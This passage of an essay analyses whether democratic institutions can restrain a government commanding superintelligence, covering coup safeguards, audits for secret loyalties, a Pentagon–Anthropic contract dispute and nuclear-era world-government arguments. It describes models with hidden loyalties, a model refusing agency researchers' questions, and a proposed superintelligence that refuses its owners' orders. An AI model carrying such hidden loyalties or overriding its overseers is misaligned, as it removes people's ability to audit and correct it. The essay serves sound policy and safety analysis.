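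These numbers are invented, and ordinarily the democracy would still be much better off, because its bad presidents leave after a few years and can't do as they please in the meantime. But if superintelligence let any one of them stay for good, frequent elections would give the wrong person more chances to win. The benefit of selection therefore depends on constraint lasting long enough for voters to correct their mistakes. During Donald Trump's rise, Davenport's *Trumping the Domestic Democratic Peace* raised the related problem that a candidate in a democracy may openly favour policies that look repressive. If voters don't dislike those policies, elections won't filter them out.

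Screening out malevolent people would also miss rulers who do terrible things out of conviction. Harff attributes the greatest death tolls, including those in the Soviet Union, China and Cambodia, to attempts to remake society according to an ideology. A sincere believer with superintelligence might be as dangerous as a sadist, and some voters would be more willing to elect him.

Some people doubt that an AI-enabled dictator would be as bad as past dictators. Seizing power with AI might take less skill at political intrigue, less desire to dominate others, and more technical understanding and foresight, so the dictator's values might be no worse than average. This is possible, but it is a guess about a kind of takeover nobody has seen, and the person best placed to seize power this way might be a head of state who rose in the usual way. An average person with unlimited power would also no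 longer have to defend his views in public, as leaders do now, and Bengio's worry that power corrupts would apply to him too. Even a well-meaning person who used AI to seize a state illegally would have misused it in the sense that matters here.

### People who have no vote

Almost all the people Rummel counts as killed by democracies were foreigners, and they died mostly in wartime. The largest share died in the bombing of German and Japanese cities in the Second World War. He also includes the British blockade that starved German civilians during and after the First World War, massacres during the American conquest of the Philippines, British concentration camps in the Boer War, and the French killing of Algerians. In his statistical work, the killing of foreigners followed a separate pattern from governments' killing of their own people, and regime type explained little of the killing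 of foreigners. He still maintained that democracies had killed fewer foreign civilians than other regimes.

These cases also help separate the effect of how rulers are chosen from the effect of how they are constrained. The British ministers who approved the bombing of German workers' homes had won office through the same system that stopped them from bombing British workers' homes. Their personalities were the same in both cases, but Germans could not vote against them or take them to a British court. The comparison is imperfect because Britain was fighting a desperate war against Germany. Still, it suggests that much of democracy's good record comes from rulers having to answer to the people they might harm, and much less from voters choosing kinder rulers.

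Rummel instead argues that governments hid these killings with censorship and lies, so democracy had in effect stopped working in these cases. The British government, for example, told the House of Commons that it was attacking military targets. On this view, a free press and honest ministers would have protected the Germans too.

Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino's *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017) makes that hard to believe. They asked Americans to imagine a war in which the president could either continue a ground invasion of Iran, in which 20,000 American soldiers would die, or drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city to force a surrender. About 60% said they would approve of the bomb if it killed 100,000 civilians, and about the same proportion approved if it killed 2 million. People may be more willing to approve of killing civilians in a hypothetical question than in a real crisis,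 and other countries' voters may differ from Americans. But these respondents knew how many civilians would die, so secrecy can't explain their answers.

The sociologist Michael Mann thinks the danger is built into the idea of rule by the people. In *The Dark Side of Democracy*, he notes that genocidal regimes have justified themselves in the people's name, and he calls modern genocide a perverted product of democracy. When "the people" means one ethnic group, other groups become outsiders in their own country. Most of the regimes he has in mind were not democracies with courts, protected rights and removable governments, so his argument doesn't refute the evidence from Rummel and Davenport, but it does show why the definition of democracy has to include the protection of minorities.

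If the United States alone held superintelligence, its government would answer to only about 4% of the world's population. The other 96% would have to rely on Americans' goodwill, treaties, or whatever their own governments could still offer in return. People in other democracies have some reason for confidence, because stable democracies have rarely if ever gone to war with one another. But that record covers only open warfare. In 1954, the United States helped overthrow Guatemala's elected government without declaring war.

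Robot armies could make voters either more or less willing to harm foreigners. Sagan and Valentino's respondents were willing to kill Iranians to save American soldiers, and a country that fights with machines has fewer soldiers to save. But fear of losing soldiers is also one of the main reasons voters oppose wars, so a president who could conquer a country without American deaths might meet little resistance at home.

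### How long democracies last

The evidence so far concerns countries while they are democracies, and some of them will not stay democratic. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), from the Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem) project at the University of Gothenburg, counted 87 democracies and 92 autocracies at the end of 2025. About 74% of the world's people lived in the autocracies. Only 31 countries, with 7% of the population, were liberal democracies, which have free elections as well as courts and legislatures that effectively limit the executive.

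Forty-four countries were becoming more autocratic, up from 12 in 2005, and 18 were becoming more democratic. Italy and the United Kingdom joined the first group in 2025. The United States, home to the leading AI companies, lost its status as a liberal democracy for the first time in over 50 years. Nord and colleagues say its elections remained largely sound, but the legislature's power to restrain the president fell by a third on their scale in one year, to its lowest point in over a century. The argument for trusting democracies with superintelligence depends on that power, among other constraints.

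V-Dem relies mostly on the judgment of more than 4,200 scholars and other country experts, and uses a statistical model to turn their ratings into scores from 0 to 1. It recalculates every country's past scores each year as the data improve. V-Dem says some countries are too close to the dividing line to classify with confidence, so the true number of democracies could be anywhere from 74 to 95.

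A more basic criticism is that experts may have become gloomier while the countries have changed less. Andrew Little and Anne Meng, in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), looked at more objective signs, such as how often incumbents lose elections, and found little evidence of a global decline over the previous decade. Their measures could miss a president who weakens the courts and the press but has not yet faced another election. Their study also predates what V-Dem reports about the United States in 2025.

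By V-Dem's own count, democracies have eroded more than they have collapsed. Between 2016 and 2025 the number of democracies fell from 95 to 87, a net loss of about 1% a year. Liberal democracies declined faster, from 45 in 2009 to 31 in 2025, or about 2.3% a year, but most of that drop was offset by a rise in the number of countries with free elections but weaker checks on power. V-Dem's founding director, Staffan Lindberg, considers the present wave of democratic decline much slower and typically less violent than those of the twentieth century, according to the political analysis site Re: Russia.

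Countries also recover from democratic decline. Ten of the 18 that V-Dem counts as democratising are reversing an earlier decline, as Brazil did after 2022. Such recoveries depend on opposition parties, judges and officials who outlast the leader who attacked them. A leader with a superintelligence loyal only to him might leave none of them able to restore democracy. The historical rate of decline could therefore understate the danger, because a lapse that would once have lasted eight years might become permanent.

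There is much better evidence that democracy restrains bad rulers than that it makes them rarer. Both claims are strongest for people who live in established liberal democracies, who have good reason to prefer that their own government, and not a dictator, command any superintelligence they live under. Foreigners have less reason to prefer a democratic holder, and those in poor or hostile countries have the least. The historical record supports the claim that democracy helps prevent misuse, but it can't show that democracy is enough, because every government in that record needed large numbers of people to carry out its orders.

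## Can democratic institutions restrain a government that commands superintelligence?

There is a simple argument that courts and elections would fail against a ruler who no longer needed large numbers of people.

### Whoever holds it can defeat the rest

Suppose DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, builds the first superintelligence, and the head of the project decides to keep it for himself. The president can send troops to seize the data centres, but the superintelligence can defeat them. Congress can order the project head to hand over control, but he can ignore the order. Elections and courts then survive only if he lets them. If the president commands the superintelligence instead, he can likewise ignore a judge who rules against him.

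On this view, it hardly matters whether a democracy or a dictatorship builds superintelligence first. Liberal democracy depends on a balance of power in which no single bad actor can do too much damage, and superintelligence ends that balance by default, even if it does exactly what its owner wants. The owner could also defeat other countries, so the likely result is a world dictatorship. Some people go further and say that the owner wouldn't need to break any laws, because a superintelligence could persuade voters to give him whatever he wanted.

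One reply is that the people who run such projects don't want to take over. Robert Oppenheimer directed the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs and made no attempt to seize power. But he couldn't have ruled America with a bomb, which can't police a city or collect taxes, and the army held the bombs anyway. Another reply is that officials would notice when a project was close to overwhelming strength and take control of it first. That would stop a rogue project head, but it would put the superintelligence in the president's hands.

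A better reply is that rival superintelligences might keep each other in check, as Bengio hoped, and expose each other's propaganda. The argument's phrase "whoever controls" superintelligence implies that only one person could control it.

Power stays divided in this way only if, at every step of AI development, many people control the current AI and the next generation is not strong enough to overpower all the copies of the last one. Suppose one project has a fifth of all AI computing power, and everyone else runs the previous generation on the rest. If strength were computing power multiplied by quality, the project's new AI would have to be more than four times as good to beat everyone else together. If only half of the others resisted, it would have to be more than twice as good. A project with half the computing power would need only a slight improvement. Real strength won't follow this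 rule exactly, but the example shows why it matters who owns the computers and whether the weaker parties act together.

Both conditions are hard to meet. The most advanced models run on supercomputers that cost more with each generation, and developers have commercial reasons to keep control of them. Companies that sell access to their models can also cut it off. Spreading AI widely also gives more people the chance to misuse it or lose control of it. Nobody knows whether progress will be slow enough to meet the second condition.

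The other option is a superintelligence that protects democracy and refuses orders to end it. Somebody would still have to train it, so the law would have to open its training to inspection before the trainers became powerful enough to refuse. If nobody could later change its purpose, nobody could correct a mistake in the design or replace present-day democracy with something better.

### Rules that close the routes to a coup

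Forethought, whose report on AI-enabled coups described the routes to power in detail, is much more hopeful. It thinks countermeasures could make the risk very low if work on them starts now, and it pairs each proposed rule with the route it is meant to block. The last column of this table lists ways a determined president might get around the rules.

| Safeguard | Step it blocks | How a president could undo it |
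|---|---|---|
| Several people share command of autonomous weapons | A leader orders robot forces to seize the state | Dismiss the officers who refuse and appoint loyal ones |
| The army buys AI from several independent projects | One developer activates secret loyalties | Exclude uncooperative suppliers, or merge the projects in the name of security |
| Independent auditors look for secret loyalties | A developer hides obedience to one person in an army's AI | Classify the training data, or choose the auditors |
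| Several public bodies oversee weapons research and factories | A leader secretly builds a new force | Move the work into a classified programme |
| Defenders get powerful cyber tools first | Plotters hack the army's systems | Keep some flaws unrepaired, supposedly for use against foreign enemies |
| Legislators, courts and all major parties have access to advanced AI | A few people gain exclusive access | Restrict the best models on security grounds |
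| Government AI may not serve a party | A leader removes checks one at a time | Present the investigation of opponents as ordinary law enforcement |

Forethought suggests two ways to divide command. Each officer could control a small group of weapons, so that a general would still need human subordinates to use a large force. Or large groups of weapons could act together only if several people approved the order. Bigger changes of plan would need more approvals, and perhaps a court could have a veto. More tentatively, Forethought suggests that autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens, so that only human soldiers could be used against an uprising. A president could try to get around that ban by calling protesters foreign agents.

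Having several suppliers helps only if their AI is independent. If five companies sell drones to an army but all used the same developer's model to design them, that developer could have corrupted every drone. Forethought also wants a remote off-switch that doesn't depend on the weapon's AI. This would be valuable if the AI had a secret loyalty, but it wouldn't restrain a president who controlled the switch.

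An auditor who can only question a model may miss a hidden loyalty. Forethought cites an experiment by Marks and colleagues (2025) in which a team with only that access failed to find a hidden objective, while teams that could study the training data found it. Forethought therefore wants auditors to see the data, the training code and the record of changes to the code. Different teams should control different stages of training, which would make it harder for one person to corrupt the whole process. Developers should also store a digital fingerprint of each finished model in several places. The fingerprint would reveal later tampering, but not a loyalty that somebody had built in earlier.

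How widely AI should be shared depends on what it can do. Forethought would share AI that is good at strategy with all political parties and even foreign governments, because it is useful to everyone and dangerous if only one person has it. It would not share AI that designs weapons so widely, since terrorists could use it. Instead, it would have several parts of government oversee that work and check what a factory could make as well as what it is supposed to make, because an automated plant for household robots might be able to switch to armed drones within days.

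Several of these safeguards would fail together if the government merged the leading laboratories into one national project. The army would have a single supplier, and outsiders would know too little about the project's AI to audit it. The project could use its own AI for audits, but that AI might have the same secret loyalty. Forethought advises against a merger unless other dangers make it necessary, which they could, because a single project might have better security and less reason to rush. If the laboratories are merged, Forethought recommends letting several companies adapt and sell the project's AI, and having legislative committees, courts and ideally allied countries oversee the work. The legislature might also have to approve the appointment and removal of senior staff. This would be particularly useful because many of the ways around the other safeguards begin with a president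 dismissing people who oppose him.

Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards, but replies that doing so takes effort and alerts other powerful people, who can resist. It also expects many leaders to be opportunists, who would seize power if an easy chance came up but wouldn't spend years creating one. That seems right, so even a safeguard with obvious flaws could prevent some coups. Forethought also hopes that everyone has reason to agree to limits now, because nobody knows who will be in a position to seize power. But a president who expects to command the first robot army can already expect to be in that position.

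### Giving Congress its own AI

People can't oversee millions of fast AI workers by reading their files. In *Liberty by Design*, Fisher (2025) expects automation to strengthen the executive most, because it already has far more staff than Congress or the courts. He would therefore give Congress AI as good as the president's and as much total computing power, and equip the courts too, ideally before the executive automates its own work.

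In 1978, Congress created inspectors general to look for abuses inside federal agencies, but it had no system for hiring and managing them, so it left that to the executive. Fisher thinks AI inspectors could report to Congress without such a system. They would see every instruction officials gave the executive's AI, as well as the AI's reasoning and output. If they found unconstitutional conduct, Congress could stop paying for the executive's computing power. He wants Congress to act quickly, because a month's delay could give the AI time to do what would now take years.

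Stopping payment works if a private company owns the computers and obeys Congress, but it wouldn't stop a president whose guards surrounded a government data centre that was already running. Congress must also want to act. V-Dem recorded a decline in its power in 2025, while people still did most of the work in both branches. AI inspectors would help legislators who lacked information, but they couldn't make a majority willing to confront a president from its own party.

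Congress would also need to know that its inspectors were honest. Fisher proposes a "trust relay", in which people audit the first AI by familiar methods while humans still do much of the work of building it, and that AI then helps audit the next. A single corrupted model could break the chain, so he wants several companies' models to check each other. If three chains each had a 10% chance of failing, and the failures were independent, all three would fail only 0.1% of the time. But companies that train on similar data with similar methods may well make the same mistakes, so the real figure could be much higher.

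Fisher also says that an AI auditor could protect companies' trade secrets by erasing its memory after finding nothing wrong. The deadline is a harder problem, because people have to start the relay before AI takes over AI research. METR estimates that AI already causes most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, which suggests that there isn't much time.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

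Forethought counts contracts among the safeguards that are hard to remove, because a government can't rewrite a supplier's terms of service on its own. A 2026 dispute in the United States tested this claim.

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. The company wanted assurances that the military would not use its model, Claude, for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. After talks failed, Pentagon head Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk under two laws in March 2026, which allowed the government to stop its contractors from using Anthropic's products.

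Anthropic sued in two courts. In August, a federal court in California struck down one designation, partly as unconstitutional retaliation against the company for speaking publicly about AI policy, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one.

The appeals court gave the government a lot of leeway. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable and, because national security was at stake, resolved ambiguities in the law in his favour. The government had shown that Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would breach its terms. The Pentagon feared that people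 could die if the AI refused to cooperate during a mission. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reports that the Pentagon skipped steps the law requires before such a decision, but that the majority called this a harmless error.

So Forethought was right that the government couldn't rewrite the company's terms, but the government could exclude the company for insisting on them. The ruling may allow the same treatment of any domestic supplier whose limits conflict with the government's aims, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*. The rule that an army should buy from several independent suppliers is also a weaker check if the government can drop those that refuse.

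The Pentagon has a serious argument. Voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company, and a supplier that could veto military operations would itself hold a great deal of unaccountable power. The dispute was over uses that the Pentagon called lawful, and it doesn't show that anyone planned to misuse Claude. The two sides also describe Anthropic's limits differently. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, complained on television in November that Anthropic's terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development. Those limits are much broader than the two Anthropic had insisted on in the talks. The article also reports that the military used Anthropic's models in the Iran war even after the talks had collapsed.

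Anthropic asked the full appeals court in October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government asked the court in November to refuse (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

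These judges were independent enough that one court ruled against the government and the other split. But the appeals court did not rule until 206 days after Hegseth's decision. At ten times the old pace, AI research would make more than five and a half years of progress in that time. Judges can issue temporary orders within days, but those would help only if the executive obeyed them.

### American oversight at the end of 2026

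The main federal arrangement for overseeing the leading developers is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September. Trump wants federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so the name covers existing AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the Accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that on the same day the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

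Officials met the signatories, which include Anthropic, on 3 December to set deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that each company agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of the year. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by then. The controls should, among other things, stop models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. They will also cover biological security, according to the Brazilian outlet TNOnline's *EUA*, and the companies will coordinate through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum.

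All this could make people less likely to lose control of an AI, and a good auditor might find a secret loyalty, though each company hires its own auditor. But the commitments announced in December address misconduct by a model, and to some extent by a company, much more than misconduct by a president. They don't limit what the government may do with AI or give Congress and the courts access to it.

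In October, Trump also created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It reports to the president and his chief of staff and is not a conventional regulator, according to Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move*. Its other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the head of the federal personnel office and Emil Michael, the Pentagon official in the Anthropic dispute. They must report by early February 2027 on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the government should do. The task force will also review how the government learns about hacks and other incidents and how it could better use its existing powers to respond, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*.

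Clayton has said that existing laws on consumer protection and product liability, along with the Justice Department and other agencies, can deal with harm from AI, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Such laws can help someone injured by a faulty product, but they were not written to stop a coup, and the Justice Department answers to the president. The task force could help the president supervise AI companies, but it can do little to help anyone keep his own power in check.

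Some American states have binding rules. A 2025 California law requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. New York passed a similar law. Whistleblower protections could help expose a secret loyalty while people still do the work. But a state can't tell the federal government how to use AI in its armed forces. The European Union's AI Act is also binding, but it exempts purely military and national security systems. China's binding rules help the ruling party control AI companies, but they provide no independent court or legislature to restrain the party.

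### Before and after the balance tips

National democracy is not sufficient, because the pessimistic argument is right about what happens once somebody commands AI that can defeat everyone else. But the argument doesn't show that somebody must reach that point. Before then, a president still needs factories, contracts with companies, money from the legislature and the cooperation of officers he hasn't yet replaced. Democratic institutions therefore protect much better against the early steps toward commanding such AI than against the last one.

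A slow transition would help only if legislators and judges used the extra time to act. A president who automated the army over twenty years, with nobody checking whose orders the weapons followed, would end up as powerful as one who did it in two. A country that had already divided command and set up honest audits might get through even a fast transition. Having the safeguards in place before the army and police are automated matters most, and the United States had few of them at the end of 2026.

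National safeguards such as dividing command and buying from several suppliers need democracy to work against the ruler himself. Autocracies can adopt them too, and dictators have often split up their armed forces so that no general could overthrow them, but in an autocracy these measures protect the ruler. To restrain him, somebody he can't dismiss must enforce them, and that requires independent courts and a legislature with real power. It probably requires competitive elections too, since competition for office seems to reduce repression more than formal limits do. A safeguard that didn't depend on the ruler's own state might not need national democracy.

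## Why might national democracy not be enough?

Divided command, outside audits and a stronger Congress might restrain an American president, but they would not restrain a foreign dictator with his own superintelligence. People who want an authority above national governments give three main reasons. The outlier argument is that one undemocratic country could overpower all the democracies. The race argument is that fear of losing to such a country would push democracies to drop their own safeguards. The accountability argument is that the leading country, however democratic at home, would have power over billions of people who can't vote there.

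### Einstein, Russell and the atomic bomb

The outlier argument began with nuclear weapons. Within days of the destruction of Hiroshima, the philosopher Bertrand Russell (1945) was writing *The Atomic Bomb*, an article arguing that either war or civilisation had to end. He wanted an international authority to have the sole power to make atomic bombs. It would control all uranium, take over every existing bomb and bomb factory, and have enough troops to guard them. He expected both the United States and the Soviet Union to refuse, because neither trusted the other.

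In the same year, Albert Einstein proposed that the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain should set up a world government and give it all their military strength. He wanted the United States and Britain to invite the Soviet Union to draft the constitution, because it was the only one of the three without the secret of the bomb, and he did not ask it to become a democracy first.

Russell also described a second-best plan in which the United States, while it alone had the bomb, could force every country outside a close American alliance to disarm. He expected any wars this required to be short. He thought respect for international justice would stop Washington from doing it, but he soon came to recommend something similar. According to *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War* (Perkins, 1994), until 1947 Russell wanted the West to threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international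 control, and he expected the threat to work. In May 1948 he wrote in a private letter that he did not think the Russians would yield without war.

Perkins thinks critics have been unfair to Russell, because someone who expects a threat to succeed isn't recommending a war. That is a moral difference, but Russell later said that you can't threaten unless you're prepared to have your bluff called.

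Russell wanted the world government to be democratic, but he would have let the Soviet Union keep its own political system and taken away only its right to arm itself and make war. Like Einstein, he thought a world authority could make undemocratic states safe enough to live with. Their argument supports the case for a democratic world government but weakens the case that national governments must be democratic too.

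### Why Russell's prediction failed

In 1950, Bertrand Russell predicted that by the end of the century, unless something quite unforeseeable occurred, humanity would die out, fall back into barbarism, or live under a single government with a monopoly of the major weapons. None of these happened. The economist Robin Hanson quotes the prediction in *Is World Government Inevitable?*, along with Russell's view that creating a world government would require force or the threat of force.

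The United States didn't exploit its nuclear monopoly. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* says that Americans seriously discussed a first strike and a world government centred on the United States. But they had only a handful of bombs at first, and Perkins accepts that Bertrand Russell was wrong about how winnable such a war was. A commenter in the online discussion *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* guesses that killing millions of people without the excuse of self-defence was politically unacceptable. The Soviet Union's first bomb test, in August 1949, ended the chance of a quick victory.

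Deterrence then did much to prevent nuclear war, which Russell had wanted a world government to do. By the mid-1960s, both superpowers had weapons that could survive a surprise attack, particularly missiles on submarines, so neither could strike first and expect to escape retaliation. Treaties helped keep the number of nuclear states down to nine.

Luck may have helped too, though historians disagree about how much. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1% a year, the world would have had a 61% chance of avoiding it in the fifty years after Russell's prediction. At 5% a year, that chance would have been 8%. The absence of nuclear war is therefore good evidence against Russell's near-certainty but weak evidence that the danger was small.

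### Would superintelligence be different?

Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* notes that officials and experts regularly compare superintelligence with the atomic bomb. The biggest difference may be in deterrence. An atomic bomb can't find the submarines that would retaliate, but a superintelligence might find them, intercept the missiles or break into the systems that launch them. It might also let a conqueror disarm his rivals without killing millions of people, which would remove the moral obstacle that perhaps held the Americans back.

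In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom proposes the hypothesis that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing terrible crimes, nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake, and people and governments have a wide variety of motives. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

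Bostrom calls the most relevant kind of vulnerability here "safe first strike". If nuclear submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, whichever superpower attacked first would have survived more or less unharmed, so each would have had reason to attack out of fear of the other. He mentions AI among the technologies that might create this situation.

Bostrom's remedy is a global body that can compel states to cooperate in such cases. It could order every state to give up the technology and inspect them as intrusively as necessary, or it could keep some of the weapons itself in case a state broke the ban. Bostrom calls this global governance, but a body with such powers would be a world government in at least one field. He says little about its dangers and doesn't conclude whether, overall, it should be created.

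His hypothesis also covers only part of what the outlier argument is about. He defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of half of world output for more than a decade. If a dictator conquered the world with few deaths and without greatly reducing economic output, that might not count as devastation.

Whether anyone could conquer the world this way depends on how suddenly superintelligence arrives. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage only if it improved military power very quickly and could defeat nuclear deterrence. If the improvement were gradual, other states could build their own systems, or attack the project while their nuclear deterrents still worked. This is a serious objection to the outlier argument, although it would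 also be dangerous for nuclear powers to bomb each other's data centres.

Domestic reform elsewhere still protects some people. Better courts in Norway wouldn't help anybody against a Chinese superintelligence, but they would protect Norwegians from their own government. Few countries can build superintelligence first, because it takes enormous data centres and advanced chips. Katzke and Futerman think the United States and its allies are uniquely well placed, with China a possible competitor. So for the first few years, the outlier argument applies mainly to China, whoever can steal the technology, and the United States if its democracy fails.

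### From inspections to a government

Once an outlier had a decisive strategic advantage, neither inspectors nor a world parliament could make it obey. The outlier argument therefore supports finding and stopping dangerous projects early. States could do this without a world government by agreeing to binding limits, admitting inspectors and promising to act together against anyone who broke the rules.

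According to The Spectator (1947), Russell thought the inspection system that American officials proposed in 1946, the basis of the Baruch Plan, might prevent countries from making atomic bombs in peacetime. But once a war began, he thought only a world government with a monopoly of the major weapons could stop them. Countries at war would presumably throw out the inspectors and start building.

This argument may be stronger for AI than it was for bombs. A country without bomb factories would need years to build them, but one that had kept its AI chips could restart a forbidden training run within days of expelling the inspectors. A treaty could reduce this danger by limiting how many advanced chips each country has, since new chip factories also take years to build. If states refused such limits, an international body would have to hold the chips, as Russell wanted his authority to hold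 the uranium. It would also need enough force to stop the strongest state from taking the chips, which would make it a world government for AI.

Even this doesn't show that the authority must be democratic. Bostrom says that, as far as his hypothesis is concerned, one superpower strong enough to impose a solution on everyone else would be enough. Russell's second-best plan relied on such a superpower.

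### How a race erodes safeguards

The race argument requires only that governments fear some state will gain a decisive advantage, not that one actually will. Bostrom gives an example from the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb. Its scientists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, until calculations showed that it wouldn't. Suppose the calculations had given a 1% chance of destroying all life, and settling the question would have taken ten more years. Everyone would have preferred to wait, but the project's leaders might have gone ahead because they feared that Hitler wouldn't wait.

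*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this reasoning mathematically. In the model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random skill level between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest skill minus safety wins. Its AI works properly with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

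Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins. If *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that nobody knows how skilled any team is, including their own. A team that reduces its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *se* to the team, so its expected gain is *εse*/*μ*. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case the reduction only makes its own AI more dangerous, for an expected loss of *ε*/*n*. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, which gives *s* = *μ*/(*en*). If *μ*/(*en*) is more than 1, they choose complete safety.

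The table shows the chance of disaster in the model when *μ* is 1, which means that the largest possible difference in skill matters as much as abandoning all precautions.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's skill | Everybody knows every team's skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

The percentages show a useful pattern, though they are not forecasts. More enmity always makes disaster more likely, and more teams usually do. An exception is when each team knows only its own skill and skill matters a great deal, because the winner of a large race is then probably very skilled and has little reason to cut corners.

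The race is safest when teams don't know how close their rivals are, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has more reason to take risks. Inspectors might therefore make the race more dangerous if they told every country how close the others were but couldn't stop anyone.

Armstrong and colleagues modelled disasters caused by AI, not the loss of democracy. To apply their model to misuse by rulers, we could treat *s* as the strength of the safeguards against a coup, and the disaster as a takeover by the winning country's own leader. Some of these safeguards, such as outside audits and oversight by several branches of government, slow a project down or expose its secrets. Others, such as storing digital fingerprints of finished models, add almost no burden, so a race gives no reason to drop them.

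The model also assumes that whoever cuts safety suffers from the disaster. But a president might not mind a disaster that made him dictator, so he could want to weaken the safeguards even without a foreign rival. A race would give him a good excuse, which an international agreement could take away, but he would still have the motive.

### The argument of *The Manhattan Trap*

In 2024, a commission that advises the United States Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AI with general human-level abilities. Katzke and Futerman reply that the usual reasons for racing to build superintelligence are also reasons not to. Supporters of a race assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act rationally to survive. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument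 and draw three conclusions from them.

First, a rival that saw the United States about to gain such an advantage would have a strong reason to attack. Good security wouldn't solve this problem, because a rival that couldn't keep up by stealing the technology would have more reason to use force. In one war game that Katzke and Futerman cite, countries that were behind regularly started a direct military conflict. Real governments might be more cautious, since players in a game risk nothing.

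Second, a system able to defeat the world's armies would be extremely dangerous if it escaped control. It would have had to improve very quickly to get so far ahead, which would have left little time to make it safe. Third, whoever controlled it could overpower the rest of the American government as easily as a foreign one, so the United States might lose the democracy it was trying to protect even if it won the race. The project would also have been rushed and secret, so the public and its representatives would have had little say in how the system worked.

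Katzke and Futerman conclude that the situation is a trust dilemma, in which each state wants to hold back if the other does. In a prisoner's dilemma, each does better by racing whatever the other does. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that the other will too.

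The result depends heavily on the reward for racing alone. If it were 9 instead of 2, a state would need to be more than 50% confident in the other's restraint. If it were 11, the states would be in a prisoner's dilemma and no amount of trust would help. Katzke and Futerman give good reasons to expect a low reward for the country as a whole, but its ruler makes the decision. A president who wanted to rule alone would welcome the concentration of power that they count as a harm. A dictator has no democracy to lose, although he might fear that the head of the project would overthrow him. The trust dilemma is therefore least plausible for the rulers most likely to misuse superintelligence.

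Even a government that cares only about survival may race to build superintelligence despite knowing the danger. In one hypothetical example, the United States thinks there is a 10% chance that it would lose control of its own superintelligence. If it doesn't build one, it thinks there is a 20% chance that China will, which it considers just as bad, so it goes ahead. If a treaty could reduce the 20% to 5%, by the same reasoning the United States would wait.

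Katzke and Futerman want a treaty of this kind. They think checking compliance would be fairly easy because a superintelligence project would need huge data centres, which other countries could see from satellites. In their view, the checks wouldn't need to be perfect, since each side would prefer mutual restraint. They admit checking would become harder if developers learned to spread training across many sites or use much less computing power.

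They also think the treaty would need little enforcement, because no rational state would want to restart the race. If they are right, the race argument supports only an agreement with good inspections, not a world government. But if a state could gain enough by racing while others held back, someone would have to threaten it with punishment severe enough to deter it. A group of powerful states might be able to deter a weaker state this way, but only an authority with superior force of its own could reliably deter the most powerful one. So the case for world government is strongest when states have the most to gain by racing, although they would then also give up the most by joining.

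### Living under another country's superintelligence

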